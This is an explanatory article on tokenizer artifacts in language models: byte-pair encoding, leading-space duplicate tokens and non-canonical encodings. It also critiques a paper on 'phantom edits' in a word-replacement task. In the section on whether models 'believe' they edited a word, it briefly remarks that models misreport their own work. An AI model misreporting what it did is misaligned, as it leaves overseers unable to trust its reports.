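# Tokenizer artifacts in language models: whitespace shifts, resegmented words and the errors they cause

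## How text becomes tokens and why one string has many encodings

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, must first convert text into them. It cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number called a token ID. This step is called encoding. The model takes in a sequence of IDs and produces further IDs one at a time, and the tokenizer turns those back into text, which is called decoding. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the word "the" at the start of a text has the ID 1169.

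Early tokenizers had vocabularies of whole words and replaced any word not on the list with an "unknown" symbol, so the word itself was lost. Most current models use subword vocabularies, in which common words have their own entries and the tokenizer builds rarer words from parts. This removes the problem of unknown words, but it also means that one string can have several encodings. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "the" as well as "th" and "e", so two different ID sequences decode to "the", and the IDs themselves don't show that both spell the same word.

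Tokenizer artifacts are errors and oddities that come from converting between text and token IDs. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked models to replace marked words in news articles. In some outputs, the IDs had changed but the visible word had not. They sorted these outputs into eight types. Whether a given case is an error depends on how tokenizers merge letters and treat spaces.

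### Byte-pair encoding

The most common method is byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data and Rico Sennrich and colleagues brought to machine translation in 2016. Training starts from single characters or, in most current models, from bytes, the units in which computers store text (an English letter takes one byte, other characters up to four). A program finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins the pair into a new piece, and records the join as a rule. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, producing an ordered list of merge rules.

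Encoding a new text uses the same list. The text starts as single characters. The tokenizer finds the highest rule on the list that applies anywhere, applies it, and continues until no rule applies. Here are five made-up rules at work on two words, with a space between the pieces:

| Rule | "Thing" | "The" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | T h i n g | T h e |
| 1. i + n → in | T h in g | T h e |
| 2. in + g → ing | T h ing | T h e |
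| 3. h + ing → hing | T hing | T h e |
| 4. T + h → Th | T hing | Th e |
| 5. Th + e → The | T hing | The |

"Thing" ends up as two tokens, T|hing, where the bar marks the boundary. Rule 4 never applies because the h is already inside "hing". The vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing", so Th|ing is another way to spell the word, but this tokenizer will never produce it.

GPT-2's real merge list treats "Thing" the same way. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the tokenizer produces T|hing (IDs 51, 722) rather than Th|ing (817, 278). GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order in which training created them, and the tokenizer applies earlier merges first, so it forms "ing" (278) and "hing" (722) before it can form "Th" (817). A tokenizer that took the longest match from the left would have started with at least "Th". Byte-pair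 encoding doesn't always find the shortest encoding either. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the nonsense word "Thinging" into three tokens, T|hing|ing, although the two tokens Th|inging would be enough.

A longer trace in the same paper follows "re-tokenized", which GPT-2 encodes as re|-|token|ized. Eight merges reduce twelve characters to four tokens: one merge inside "re", four inside "token" and three inside "ized". The merges are applied in list order, so they move back and forth between the parts, but none crosses from one part into another, so each part is encoded as it would be alone.

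### Pre-tokenization and the space before a word

Most tokenizers first split the text into coarse chunks by a fixed rule, usually a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), and then merge only within each chunk. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, calls these chunks pretokens and notes that no learned token ever crosses a split point. One rule it describes groups digits in threes from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1|234|567. Pre-tokenization is optional, and *GPT-SW3* (2023), a language model for the Nordic languages, does not use an explicit pre-tokenization step.

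What the splitting rule does with spaces matters most for the artifacts. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, from the company that maintains the most widely used library for open models, runs GPT-2's rule on the sentence "Hello, how are  you?", with two spaces before "you". Writing ␣ for a space, the pretokens are:

Hello | , | ␣how | ␣are | ␣ | ␣you | ?

Each word is grouped with the space before it, and the extra space becomes a separate pretoken. The rule for T5, an older Google model, splits the same sentence only at whitespace. The comma and the question mark stay attached to their words, and no pretoken contains the extra space.

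Joining each space to the following word saves tokens, since most spaces then don't need their own. But many words then need two vocabulary entries, one with a leading space and one without. Land and Meister (2026) show this with cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022. In "to be or not to be", the first "to" has no space before it and the second does, so they have different IDs and separate embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token and adjusts in training. With capitalized forms included, one word can have up to six entries.

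Google's tokenizers work on the same principle. In the Gemma documentation's *Tokenizer* tutorial, " hello" encodes to 25612 and "hello" to 17534. (The tutorial loads the tokenizer of Gemma 3, though the vocabulary size it prints, 256,000, is that of Gemma 2.)

A word can split into tokens differently depending on whether a space precedes it. Land and Meister give the example of "together", which may be one token after a space but two (to|gether) without one. They count 5,178 words in cl100k that are a single token in one form and split in the other.

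According to *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023), Google's tokenizer library SentencePiece first replaces each space with a visible mark, ▁, which becomes part of the following word's first token. The library can also add this mark to the start of the whole text, as a "dummy prefix", so that the opening word takes its space-prefixed form like any other. Not every model family uses this option, so the opening word of a text can be space-prefixed in one family and bare in another.

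### Which algorithm Gemma 3 uses

Ayoobi and colleagues made their most detailed count of changed IDs on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, and they say its tokenizer uses Unigram. Unigram is the main alternative to byte-pair encoding and has no merge list. Instead, each vocabulary entry has a probability, and the tokenizer divides the text into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product. If Gemma 3 worked like this, merge order could not explain its encodings.

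Google's documentation doesn't settle whether Gemma's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding or Unigram. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "a SentencePiece tokenizer with split digits, preserved whitespace, and byte-level encodings", with 262,000 entries, which Gemini 2.0 also uses. Google's *Gemma explained* also mentions only SentencePiece, and the tutorial names no algorithm. The SentencePiece library can train either kind of tokenizer, and the GPT-SW3 developers used it to train a byte-pair one. The Unigram label may have come from assuming that SentencePiece means Unigram.

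Most of the evidence from outside Google favours byte-pair encoding. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examined the merge list of an earlier Gemma tokenizer and found that its first 1,395 merges joined only runs of newlines, tabs and spaces, apparently added by hand. A Unigram tokenizer would have no merge list. Vieira and colleagues also count Gemma among the byte-pair models. Hugging Face's *Gemma* page calls the tokenizer "Based on byte-level Byte-Pair-Encoding", but a page in its *Transformers documentation* for a release candidate says that the tokenizer uses a Unigram model.

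The most direct evidence on Gemma 3 comes from an individual user, fs90, who converted Google's tokenizer file into readable form in *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*. According to fs90, each entry has a score that determines the order of merges, and the tokenizer matches 6,410 special entries (HTML tags, runs of spaces, runs of newlines) whole before any merging begins. When fs90 treated those entries as ordinary ones, 11 percent of 1,380 test documents came out differently from SentencePiece's own result. The other 89 percent matched, which would be surprising if the file held a Unigram model. This is one person's reading of a file, but it agrees with the older evidence, and the tokenizer appears to use byte-pair encoding.

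The mistake matters little for the artifacts, because a Unigram tokenizer also produces one preferred encoding for each string, although its vocabulary allows others.

### Encoding and decoding as functions

Vieira and colleagues treat encoding and decoding as two functions. The encoder takes any string of characters and returns one sequence of token IDs. The decoder takes any sequence of IDs, looks up the text of each token, and writes the texts one after another. The pair has to satisfy one condition:

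decode(encode(s)) = s, for every string s.

A tokenizer is exact if encoding any text into token IDs and then decoding them returns the original text. T5's tokenizer discards surplus spaces, so it fails this condition for some strings. Vieira and colleagues require an exact tokenizer, which excludes tokenizers like T5's.

Decoding a sequence of token IDs t and then encoding the result may not return t. With GPT-2, the sequence 817, 278 decodes to "Thing", but "Thing" encodes to 51, 722. The canonical encoding of a string is the sequence the tokenizer produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to exactly the same string is a non-canonical encoding. The round-trip test tells the two apart by decoding a sequence, encoding the result and checking whether it matches the original sequence.

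Developers prepare training text by running it through the encoder, so the training data contains only canonical encodings. A model can still generate non-canonical encodings, because at each step it gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, though often a tiny one.

How many encodings does a string have? A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either is a token boundary or isn't. That makes 2^(n−1) ways to cut the string. It is an upper limit, since every piece must also be in the vocabulary. (For scripts whose characters take several bytes, a byte-level tokenizer can cut inside a character too, and n is then the number of bytes.) "Thing" has five letters and so 2^4 = 16 possible cuts. With the five rules in the table above, only seven of them use pieces that exist:

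T|hing, T|h|ing, T|h|in|g, T|h|i|n|g, Th|ing, Th|in|g, Th|i|n|g

Only T|hing is canonical. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) use a diagram to count a string's encodings. Each position in the string is a point, and each vocabulary entry that matches the text between two positions is an arrow from the first to the second. Every path from the start to the end is one encoding. The paths are counted backwards from the end, and each point's count is the sum of the counts at the points its arrows reach. Ghosh and Jyothi produce their test inputs by using these counts to draw encodings at random, with every encoding equally likely.

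The number of possible encodings grows quickly with the length of the text. "Hello, world" has twelve characters and can have at most 2,048 encodings; Vieira and colleagues report hundreds under a real vocabulary. A sentence of 60 characters can have at most about 5.8 × 10^17. Most of these encodings split the text into more tokens than the canonical one does. A few use fewer tokens, like Th|inging, but Ghosh and Jyothi regard such cases as rare enough to ignore.

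### Encoding two pieces separately

Non-canonical sequences also arise without a model generating them. Encoding two pieces of text separately and concatenating their IDs can give a different result from encoding the joined text. In GPT-2, "th" is 400 and "e" is 68, but "the" is 1169. Similarly, "tha" (12898) and "n" (77) become "than" (14813), and adding "ks" (591) gives "thanks" (27547), which is also a single token. Other pairs don't change, such as "t" and a full stop, which are 83, 13 whether encoded separately or together.

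Vieira and colleagues prove that, for byte-pair encoding without pre-tokenization, a token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. Joining two canonical sequences therefore produces a non-canonical one only if the pair of tokens where they meet is non-canonical.

Pre-tokenization sometimes breaks this rule. GPT-2 encodes "Hi," followed by two newlines as 17250, 11, 628, with one token for both newlines. Adding the letter "I" at the end changes the encoding to 17250, 11, 198, 198, 40, because the splitting rule now puts each newline in its own chunk and no merge can join them. The pair 198, 198 is therefore canonical in the longer text but non-canonical in the shorter one. Grouping digits from the right must have a similar effect, since appending an 8 to 1234567 changes every group, from 1|234|567 to 12|345|678. A program that encodes parts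 of a prompt separately, such as an instruction and a document, and then joins them can easily produce a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce for the whole text.

### Three reasons why the IDs of a word can differ

The same word may appear twice, or once in a model's input and once in its output, with different token IDs. This can happen in three ways, each of which needs a different explanation.

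Two different token sequences can decode to the same string, byte for byte. The tokenizer would produce only one of them, and the other is called non-canonical. In an example from Ayoobi and colleagues, "unbelievable" is a single token (ID 66917), but a model may write it as un|bel|ievable (IDs 602, 8145, 179086), which is non-canonical. The two versions decode to the same string as long as both have a leading space or neither does.

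Both encodings may also be canonical, each in its own place, because the character before the word differs. In "to be or not to be", for example, only the second "to" has a space before it, so the two are encoded differently. Such a pair is a context variant, not an error, and any text that uses a word both at the start of a line and in the middle of a sentence will normally contain both forms. Context variants are easy to misread when one form is split and the other is not. For example, the tokenizer may encode " together" as one token but produce to|gether when a quotation mark or bracket replaces the space. Someone who finds the first form in the input and the second in the output may wrongly conclude that the model split the word.

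The remaining possibility is that the strings are different and match only after a program strips or collapses the whitespace. In another of Ayoobi and colleagues' examples, the input has the space-prefixed form of "However" and the output has a newline token followed by the bare form. Ayoobi and colleagues describe the simpler swap, a space-prefixed token for its bare twin, as decoding to the same string "after whitespace normalization during detokenization". But a decoder that only looks up tokens and joins their texts doesn't normalize whitespace. Hugging Face's Gemma tokenizer has an option to clean up spaces after decoding, but it is off by default. With that setting, the whitespace difference remains in the decoded text and disappears only if the script that compares the two words removes it.

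## The word-replacement experiment and the phantom edit

Ayoobi and colleagues tested whether a model treats two ID sequences for one word as the same word. The model receives a news article with some words in square brackets and has to return the article with those words replaced and everything else unchanged. Because the task is simple and needs no specialist knowledge, they argue, failures point to the conversion between text and IDs rather than to gaps in what the model knows.

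The articles come from XSUM, a collection of BBC news stories that researchers use to study summarization. Ayoobi and colleagues took articles of 100 to 600 words and put brackets around 5 percent of the words that were not stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). A 400-word article in which half the words are stop words would have ten bracketed words.

They ran the models at temperature 1.0. At this setting the program draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 2 percent comes up about once in fifty draws. Some outputs therefore had a low probability under the model, and a second run on the same article could come out differently.

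The experiment has more than 11,000 trials, all on open models. The paper's text speaks of ten models but lists eleven. Spread evenly over eleven, 11,000 trials would be 1,000 for each. Every result falls into one of three classes:

| Class | Visible word | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | a new word | new |
| Unchanged | the same word | the same |
| Different | the same word | new |

The name "Different" refers only to the IDs. In these cases, called phantom edits, the output has new IDs where the marked word stood, but the word is still there. A comparison of IDs would count the edit as done, while anyone reading the output would see that nothing has changed and count these cases as failures, along with the Unchanged ones.

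Ayoobi and colleagues give the rates for each model only in a chart. In the text, they call the share of Different cases "non-trivial" and report that larger models have the problem too.

Some of the marked words may have no good replacement. If a report says a clinic opened in February, a careful editor asked to replace "February" might well keep it, because any other month would make the report false. Names and acronyms raise the same difficulty. Ayoobi and colleagues don't expect a model to swap "HIV" for another acronym, and suggest writing out the full phrase instead. But one of their examples is "Clements", which looks like a surname and has no longer form. The three classes don't distinguish words the model failed to replace from words it had good reason to keep.

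### From changed IDs to a fault in the tokenizer

In a Different case, the marked word's IDs in the output differ from those in the input. The paper argues that because a model works on IDs and never sees letters, it can treat the two sequences as different words and the edit as made, even though the tokenizer turns both into the same visible word. The paper therefore attributes the error to the tokenizer and concludes that developers should repair tokenizers before paying for larger models.

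Each step needs its own support. The IDs could change for reasons unrelated to an attempted edit. A model could also write new IDs without treating them as a new word. Even if a model did mistake new IDs for a new word, it would still be unclear whether to blame the tokenizer, which encoded the input correctly, or the model, which chose the output tokens.

### What changed in Gemma 3's outputs

Ayoobi and colleagues examined the changes more closely for one model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They marked words of 3 to 15 characters, kept only the Different cases, and counted each word's tokens in the input and in the output.

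| Change in the number of tokens | Share of Different cases |
|---|---|
| Same number | about 78% |
| – of these, one token to one token | 72.2% |
| More tokens in the output | 19.7% |
| Fewer tokens in the output | 2.3% |

In the largest group, one token has become one other token. Ayoobi and colleagues explain these cases by the pairs of vocabulary entries that differ only in a leading space, and this must be nearly right. A vocabulary lists each piece of text once, so two single tokens with different IDs have different texts. (Gemma's vocabulary has an exception of sorts, since it also contains entries for single bytes, as fs90 describes, and one of these can duplicate a letter. But a byte spells at most one character, and the words here have at least three.)

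In 72.2 percent of the Different cases, therefore, the input and the output did not decode to the same string. They differed in something the comparison ignored, almost certainly the space. The paper presents the phantom edit as a result of many ID sequences decoding to one identical string, but that description can fit at most the other 27.8 percent.

The real share is probably smaller. Ayoobi and colleagues mention newline and whitespace tokens among the reasons for high token counts, so their count for a word can include the whitespace around it. In the "However" example from the previous section, the newline adds a token without changing how the letters are split.

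They also ask why models so often write a word with more tokens and so rarely with fewer, and suggest that models seldom "repair" a clumsy encoding. This is partly because a word that starts as one token can't lose any. At least 72.2 percent of the Different cases started that way, so at most 27.8 percent had a token to lose. If all of those began with several tokens, about 8 percent of them lost some. If instead every split started from a single token, only 8.1 percent of the cases began with several tokens, and more than a quarter of those lost some. A fair comparison would count how many words with several input tokens gained tokens and how many lost them.

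A related question in the paper is why the tokenizer sometimes uses more tokens than a word needs. Often the shorter encoding belongs to a different string. For example, "together" may be a single token only when it follows a space, so without the space there is no shorter encoding for a model to restore.

### What a bracket does to the word after it

Most of the changed IDs therefore occur because the word's token includes the preceding space in one place but not in the other. The experiment causes this difference by putting a bracket between the space and the word.

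Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, set out the splitting rules of cl100k, which Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also use. A run of letters takes along the one character before it, unless that character is a letter, a digit or a line break. A run of punctuation takes along one space before it. Here is what the rules do to part of a sentence, with and without brackets:

- opened in February after → opened | ␣in | ␣February | ␣after
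- opened in [February] after → opened | ␣in | ␣[ | February | ] | ␣after

In the second line, the tokenizer reaches the space after "in" and first tries the rule for words. That rule requires a letter after the space, but the next character is a bracket, so the punctuation rule applies and groups the space with the bracket. "February" then gets its bare form, without a leading space. The closing bracket stands alone because a space follows it.

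The details vary between tokenizers, but the outcome for the word can hardly differ. The space-prefixed token decodes to a space followed by "February", but in the bracketed text the character before the F is a bracket. A tokenizer that has to reproduce its input exactly can't use that token there.

Suppose now that a model ignores the instruction and simply copies the word. Whether the copy counts as Unchanged or Different depends on whether the model also copies the brackets, and on where the scoring script gets the IDs of the input word:

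| Source of the input word's IDs | Output keeps the brackets | Output drops the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| The bracketed prompt (bare form) | bare form, so Unchanged | space-prefixed form, so Different |
| The original article (space-prefixed form) | bare form, so Different | space-prefixed form, so Unchanged |

The script could also encode the word by itself. Gemma's tokenizer adds no space at the start of a text. In the Gemma documentation, the first piece of "Derinkuyu is an underground city." is "Der" and the fourth is " is". Encoding the word alone with Gemma would therefore give the bare form and the results in the upper row, while a tokenizer that adds a dummy prefix would give the results in the lower row.

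In each row, one of the two faithful copies appears as a phantom edit, though neither contains an error. The model wrote the word with the token that its surroundings require, and the two encodings are what the previous section calls context variants.

Ayoobi and colleagues don't explain how they matched the IDs of the input word with those in the output, or whether the brackets stayed in the output. Their "However" example gives the input as the space-prefixed form, which can't occur directly after a bracket. So unless the brackets had spaces inside them, the script didn't read the input IDs from the bracketed prompt. It may have read them from the original article, in which case every copy that kept its brackets would count as Different.

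The token counts for Gemma 3 fit this reading. If words went from the space-prefixed to the bare form, most changes would be one-to-one, since most common words have a token for each form. Words like "together" would produce some apparent splits. But the counts don't prove it. A model that wrote non-canonical encodings would also tend to use more tokens than the input, so the splits could come from either source. The model could also have produced the one-to-one changes by moving words to the start of a line, as with "However".

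If brackets are the cause, the rate of Different cases partly measures how a model formats its output. The instruction to leave everything else unchanged doesn't make clear whether the brackets should stay. If one model usually keeps them and another usually drops them, the two may get very different scores even if they copied the text equally well. Larger models wouldn't necessarily do better, because the encoding would be correct and there would be no encoding error for them to overcome. Different cases in larger models are therefore weak evidence that the tokenizer causes errors.

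The outputs could show whether this happened. A model normally treats all the brackets in an article alike, so if brackets explain the phantom edits, nearly all the words it copied within one article should fall into the same class. If the edits instead come from confusion about individual words, Unchanged and Different should be mixed within an article.

Another check would be to repeat the experiment with an asterisk after the word instead of brackets. In "opened in February* after", the space stays attached to "February", so dropping the asterisk doesn't change how the word is encoded. If phantom edits became rare with asterisks, that would mean the brackets had caused most of them.

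### Brackets at the start of a line

A marked word at the start of a line is split differently because there is no space for the bracket to join. Under the rules that Zai and Klampanos describe, the bracket instead joins the word as the one preceding character allowed, so "[February" becomes a single chunk. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes the same behaviour for the splitting rule of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, which keeps the parenthesis in "(can't" with the word after it.

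Inside a chunk, the merge rules can join the punctuation to the letters, and they do so for common combinations. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer encodes ".append", which is frequent in Python code, as one token. The paper also tests a rule that keeps such punctuation separate, but it recommends GPT-4's rule, which compressed text 5 percent better with no significant loss in performance.

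When a punctuation mark and a word share a token, the word has no token IDs of its own. A script that looks for the word's IDs has to use the joint token or encode the word again, and either choice can make a copied word look different from the original. The vocabulary determines whether "[February" splits into a bracket and the bare word.

Single quotation marks can also change how a word is split. Zai and Klampanos point out that the rule for contractions such as "I'd" wrongly matches the opening quotation mark and the D in a quotation that begins with "Does", splitting the text into 'D|oes. By the same rule, if a model replaced the brackets around "December" with single quotation marks at the start of a line, the text would be split into 'D|ecember. The letters would fall into different tokens than before, but this is the canonical encoding.

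A script that compares words by their IDs can report a difference even within a single unedited text. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Tokenizer mapping the same token to multiple token_ids*, a user was confused to find that the piece "token" had two IDs in different occurrences of "tokenize".

### Does the model believe that it changed the word?

Ayoobi and colleagues write that the model is "internally 'believing' an edit has occurred". But they observed only an output that contains the old word under new IDs, which could have several causes. The model may have found no suitable replacement for the word. It may have copied the word, as models often do when they reproduce a long passage. Or it may have tried to change the word and produced a variant of it, as they assume.

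The researchers' script makes the comparison that reveals the new IDs. The dispute is over whether anything in the model makes a similar comparison and concludes from it that the edit is complete. The outputs alone can't settle this.

A faithful copy may even be evidence against the claim. Suppose that "February" follows a space earlier in a text and a model then writes the word after a bracket. The model must produce a different token from the earlier one, and it must be the right token for that word. A model that treated the two forms as unrelated words could hardly do this reliably. The change of ID would here result from the model having learned that the two forms are equivalent, whereas the paper treats the change as a sign that the model has not learned this.

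Since the two forms of a word so often replace each other in the Different cases, the paper also concludes that their embeddings are not close enough for the model to recognize them as equivalent. It infers this from the counts and does not measure the embeddings. The embeddings also have to differ somewhat, or the model couldn't tell which form to write directly after a bracket and which to write after another word, and would get the spacing wrong.

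*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) studies this more directly. It notes that researchers had proposed several remedies for near-duplicate vocabulary entries without properly measuring how much harm the duplicates do. Its experiment duplicates every entry in a model's vocabulary, so that the two copies mean exactly the same thing, and measures how well the model applies what it learns about one copy to the other. This is harder to measure with natural pairs, such as "February" with and without a space, because the two forms also differ in where they occur.

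Research surveyed in *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* suggests that models largely understand words split into unusual pieces, though less well as the text is split more finely. Models therefore probably don't treat every new split of a word as a new word.

A more direct test of the claim about belief could be to ask the model, after it has returned the article, which of the marked words it had replaced. The output would have to stay in the model's context with its original IDs, since turning it into text and encoding it again might remove some of the IDs in question. Models misreport their own work for many reasons, so the answers would mean little by themselves. But if a model claimed much more often in Different cases than in Unchanged ones that it had replaced the word, this would support Ayoobi and colleagues. Equal rates would suggest that the new IDs had not misled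 it. The brackets would have to be the same in both groups, since a model might take a missing bracket as a sign that it had replaced the word.

As future work, Ayoobi and colleagues propose giving a model the same string in two encodings and checking whether its arithmetic or step-by-step reasoning changes. This would test their broader claim, that some apparent failures of reasoning begin in the tokenizer, more directly than word replacement does. The replacement task doesn't vary the encoding of a fixed input string, so it can't show that an alternative encoding makes a model reason worse.

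### Blocking the tokens of phantom edits

In the paper's only intervention, Ayoobi and colleagues prevented models from writing certain tokens. They collected the output IDs that had produced Different cases and masked them, setting their probabilities to zero before each draw and scaling up the other probabilities so that they again added up to one. The tokenizer, the embeddings and the rest of the model did not change.

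With the mask, the share of Different cases fell to between about 0 and 5 percent in every model. In most models, the share of Unchanged cases also fell, and real replacements became more common. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models could already produce good replacements, but that phantom edits were the "path of least resistance" until the mask blocked them and the models had to use another word. They call the mask a superficial remedy because it doesn't change the vocabulary, but take its success as evidence that the tokenizer had caused many of the failures.

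The mask would work just as well on plain copying. Take a model that is about to copy "February" and suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the following probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Without the mask | With "February" masked |
|---|---|---|
| February | 60% | 0% |
| F (the start of another encoding of "February") | 2% | 5% |
| Tokens that begin other words | 38% | 95% |

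Without the mask, the model copies the word in about 62 percent of draws. With the mask, it can copy the word only through the F, which happens in at most 5 percent of draws. Replacements therefore rise from about 38 percent to at least 95 percent, although the model has learned nothing and was never mistaken about its output. They rise because removing the most likely token makes the others more likely, regardless of why that token was likely.

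The test therefore needs a control. The experimenters could mask the copied tokens in the Unchanged cases, where the model copied the word with the same IDs. These cases contain no phantom edits for masking to correct. If masking still produced as many new words as it did in the Different cases, the original result would show only that a model can't copy a word when the program forbids its tokens.

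The control could also support Ayoobi and colleagues. With the mask applied, the models might spell the same word with other tokens in Unchanged cases but choose a new word in Different cases. That would suggest that they had been closer to a real replacement in the Different cases from the start.

Ayoobi and colleagues attribute the fall in Unchanged cases to the redistribution of probability, since removing some likely tokens makes other words more likely. This is probably correct, but the same process could also explain the fall in Different cases without a false belief. If the program applied one list of masked IDs to all articles, a token from a phantom edit in one article would also be unavailable for an ordinary copy in another.

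Such a list could also damage other parts of the output. A mask that applies throughout the text blocks a token even where the word has no brackets and the model is supposed to keep it. To judge the mask as a remedy, we would need to know how many words of each kind, marked and unmarked, it changed.

In the few remaining Different cases, the models wrote the same word with IDs that were not on the list. Ayoobi and colleagues say these alternative sequences still deceive the models. It is at least as natural to say that the models were trying to reproduce the word and used the tokens they had left.

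### What remains after the objections

Models told to replace a word sometimes returned the same word, regardless of how the scoring script handled the brackets. Both the Different cases and the Unchanged cases show this, and together they are a better measure of how often a visible replacement failed to appear than either class alone. The objections concern only the division between the two classes and the paper's explanation based on that division.

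The experiment also shows that token IDs are a poor test of whether two words are the same. A program that counted any change of IDs as an edit would record replacements that no reader could find. The paper attributes this error to the models, but the evidence that such a program would make it is much stronger.

Some of the phantom edits may involve two encodings of one string. Models do occasionally write non-canonical sequences, as *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* also reports, and the un|bel|ievable example from the previous section may be one. For Gemma 3, the count of one-to-one changes shows that such cases make up at most 27.8 percent of the Different class. If that class were, say, a tenth of all trials, they would occur in fewer than 3 in 100 trials.

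Finding the actual number would require the full output of each Different case, including its IDs and the characters around the word. One could then sort the eight kinds of phantom edit that Ayoobi and colleagues distinguish into those that the surrounding text explains and those in which the model departed from its tokenizer.

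## Changes at the edge of a word

The first three kinds on Ayoobi and colleagues' list concern the space before a word. In all three, the word's own token changes from the space-prefixed form to the bare form, and the kinds differ only in what stands in front of it. With ↵ for a newline, the examples are:

| Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace-boundary shift | ␣February | February |
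| Whitespace detachment | ␣Guy | ␣ + Guy |
| Newline substitution | ␣However | ↵ + However |

The shift is by far the most common, since it almost certainly explains the 72.2 percent of Gemma 3's phantom edits that replaced one token with one other token.

Detaching the space from a word does not change the text. A space token followed by "Guy" decodes to the same bytes as the single token ␣Guy. The tokenizer would produce the single token, so the two-token version is a non-canonical encoding.

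In newline substitution, the model changes the text by writing a newline where the article has a space. The bare form of "However" is correct after a newline, so the encoding may have no error.

A whitespace-boundary shift is harder to classify, because the result depends on the neighbouring token. Suppose a model copies "opened in February" and writes the bare form of the last word:

- If nothing else changes, the text becomes "opened inFebruary". The string has lost a character, and only a comparison that strips whitespace would count the word as unaltered.
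- If the model has put a bracket or a quotation mark before the word, the bare form is the right one, and the two forms are context variants.
- If the token before the word supplies the missing space, the decoded text is unchanged. When that token is a single space, this is detachment.

Ayoobi and colleagues define the shift only by the change of token, so their definition covers the first two cases and overlaps with detachment in the third. Current models rarely run words together, so most shifts probably occur when a different character comes before the word.

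A lost space shows up in the decoded text only if the tokenizer records spaces. Some older tokenizers split "Hello world." into "Hello", "world" and "." without recording which pieces had a space between them. Taku Kudo and John Richardson describe this problem in *SentencePiece* (2018), which introduced the library of that name.

### Detachment and reattachment

Ayoobi and colleagues divide the second kind into two types. In "whitespace reattachment", ␣Saturday becomes "an explicit space token together with the same word token". In "whitespace detachment", ␣Guy becomes a space token and the word token without its leading space.

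Both definitions start with a space-prefixed token and produce a separate space token. They describe the same change if "the same word token" means the word without its leading space, which is the more likely reading. If it means ␣Saturday itself, the output contains two spaces, which contradicts the paper's statement that these segmentations decode to identical strings.

The reverse change, from ␣ + Guy to ␣Guy, could be called "reattachment". A model could make that change only if the input contained the space as a separate token, which a tokenizer with ␣Guy in its vocabulary wouldn't normally produce. The separate space could appear if a program encoded "a " and "Guy" separately and joined the IDs. The model would then be turning a non-canonical encoding into the canonical one.

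A space can be a separate token even when nothing has gone wrong. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a speech-recognition model built on OpenAI's Whisper, reports that 13 percent of the spaces in a large set of speech transcripts became separate tokens when encoded with Whisper's vocabulary. These tokens were canonical because the tokenizer itself produced them. Presumably, the vocabulary had no entry joining those spaces to the first letters of the words that followed.

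Numbers are a regular exception in cl100k. Under the splitting rules that Zai and Klampanos describe, a run of digits, unlike a run of letters, can't include the space before it, so "In 2024" splits into In | ␣ | 202 | 4. The detached space is the normal encoding here, and a model has no space-prefixed number to shift from.

### Why a vocabulary holds both forms

The second form of a word is a side effect of the splitting rule, which groups a space with the next word. This makes ␣to and "to" different chunks, and training creates an entry for each if both are frequent enough.

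GPT-2's token IDs show how early in training a tokenizer can join a space to a word. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the ID of " is", with its leading space, as 318. The first 256 IDs belong to single bytes and the rest follow the order of merges, so " is" came from the 63rd merge. The token "the", without a space, has the ID 1169 and came from the 914th merge, although "the" is a more common word than "is". The word usually follows a space, so the form without one occurs less often.

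Dropping either form of a word from the vocabulary would produce longer token sequences. Without the forms that include a leading space, every space would need its own token, and "to be or not to be" would take eleven tokens instead of six. If the bare forms were dropped instead, the tokenizer would have to break up words that follow a newline, a bracket or a quotation mark.

### What the duplicates cost

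Land and Meister measured how much of a vocabulary the duplicates fill. They trained ordinary leading-space tokenizers for six languages, each with 34,685 entries, and counted the entries that differ from another entry only by a leading space or only by capitalization. With byte-pair encoding, the shares were:

| Language | Differ only by a space | Differ only by capitalization |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.3% | 37.4% |
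| German | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| Finnish | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| Russian | 19.3% | 17.4% |
| Arabic | 20.4% | 2.1% |
| Korean | 38.8% | 3.5% |

An entry can count in both columns. The space duplicates ranged from 18.4 to 38.6 percent with a second training method, a variant of Unigram.

These figures count both entries of a pair, so storing each pair once would free only half as many entries, or about 4,400 in English (13 percent of the vocabulary). A bigger vocabulary doesn't reduce the share of duplicates. On one mixture of English and Korean text, the share was 35.3 percent with 34,685 entries and 37.0 percent with 64,000 learned ones.

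Some of the pairs are useful. The bare entry "able" can be the end of "readable" as well as a copy of the word "able", and a model may benefit from keeping the two uses apart. Land and Meister make a similar point about "ing", which often means something different at the end of a word than in the middle. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on the waste. Korean may have so many pairs partly because it attaches particles to the ends of nouns, and the same short syllables can also begin words.

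Land and Meister found that the cl100k vocabulary stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 771 of these words, it has all six forms: lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space. Together, these 3,784 words take up almost 16,000 of the vocabulary's roughly 100,000 entries.

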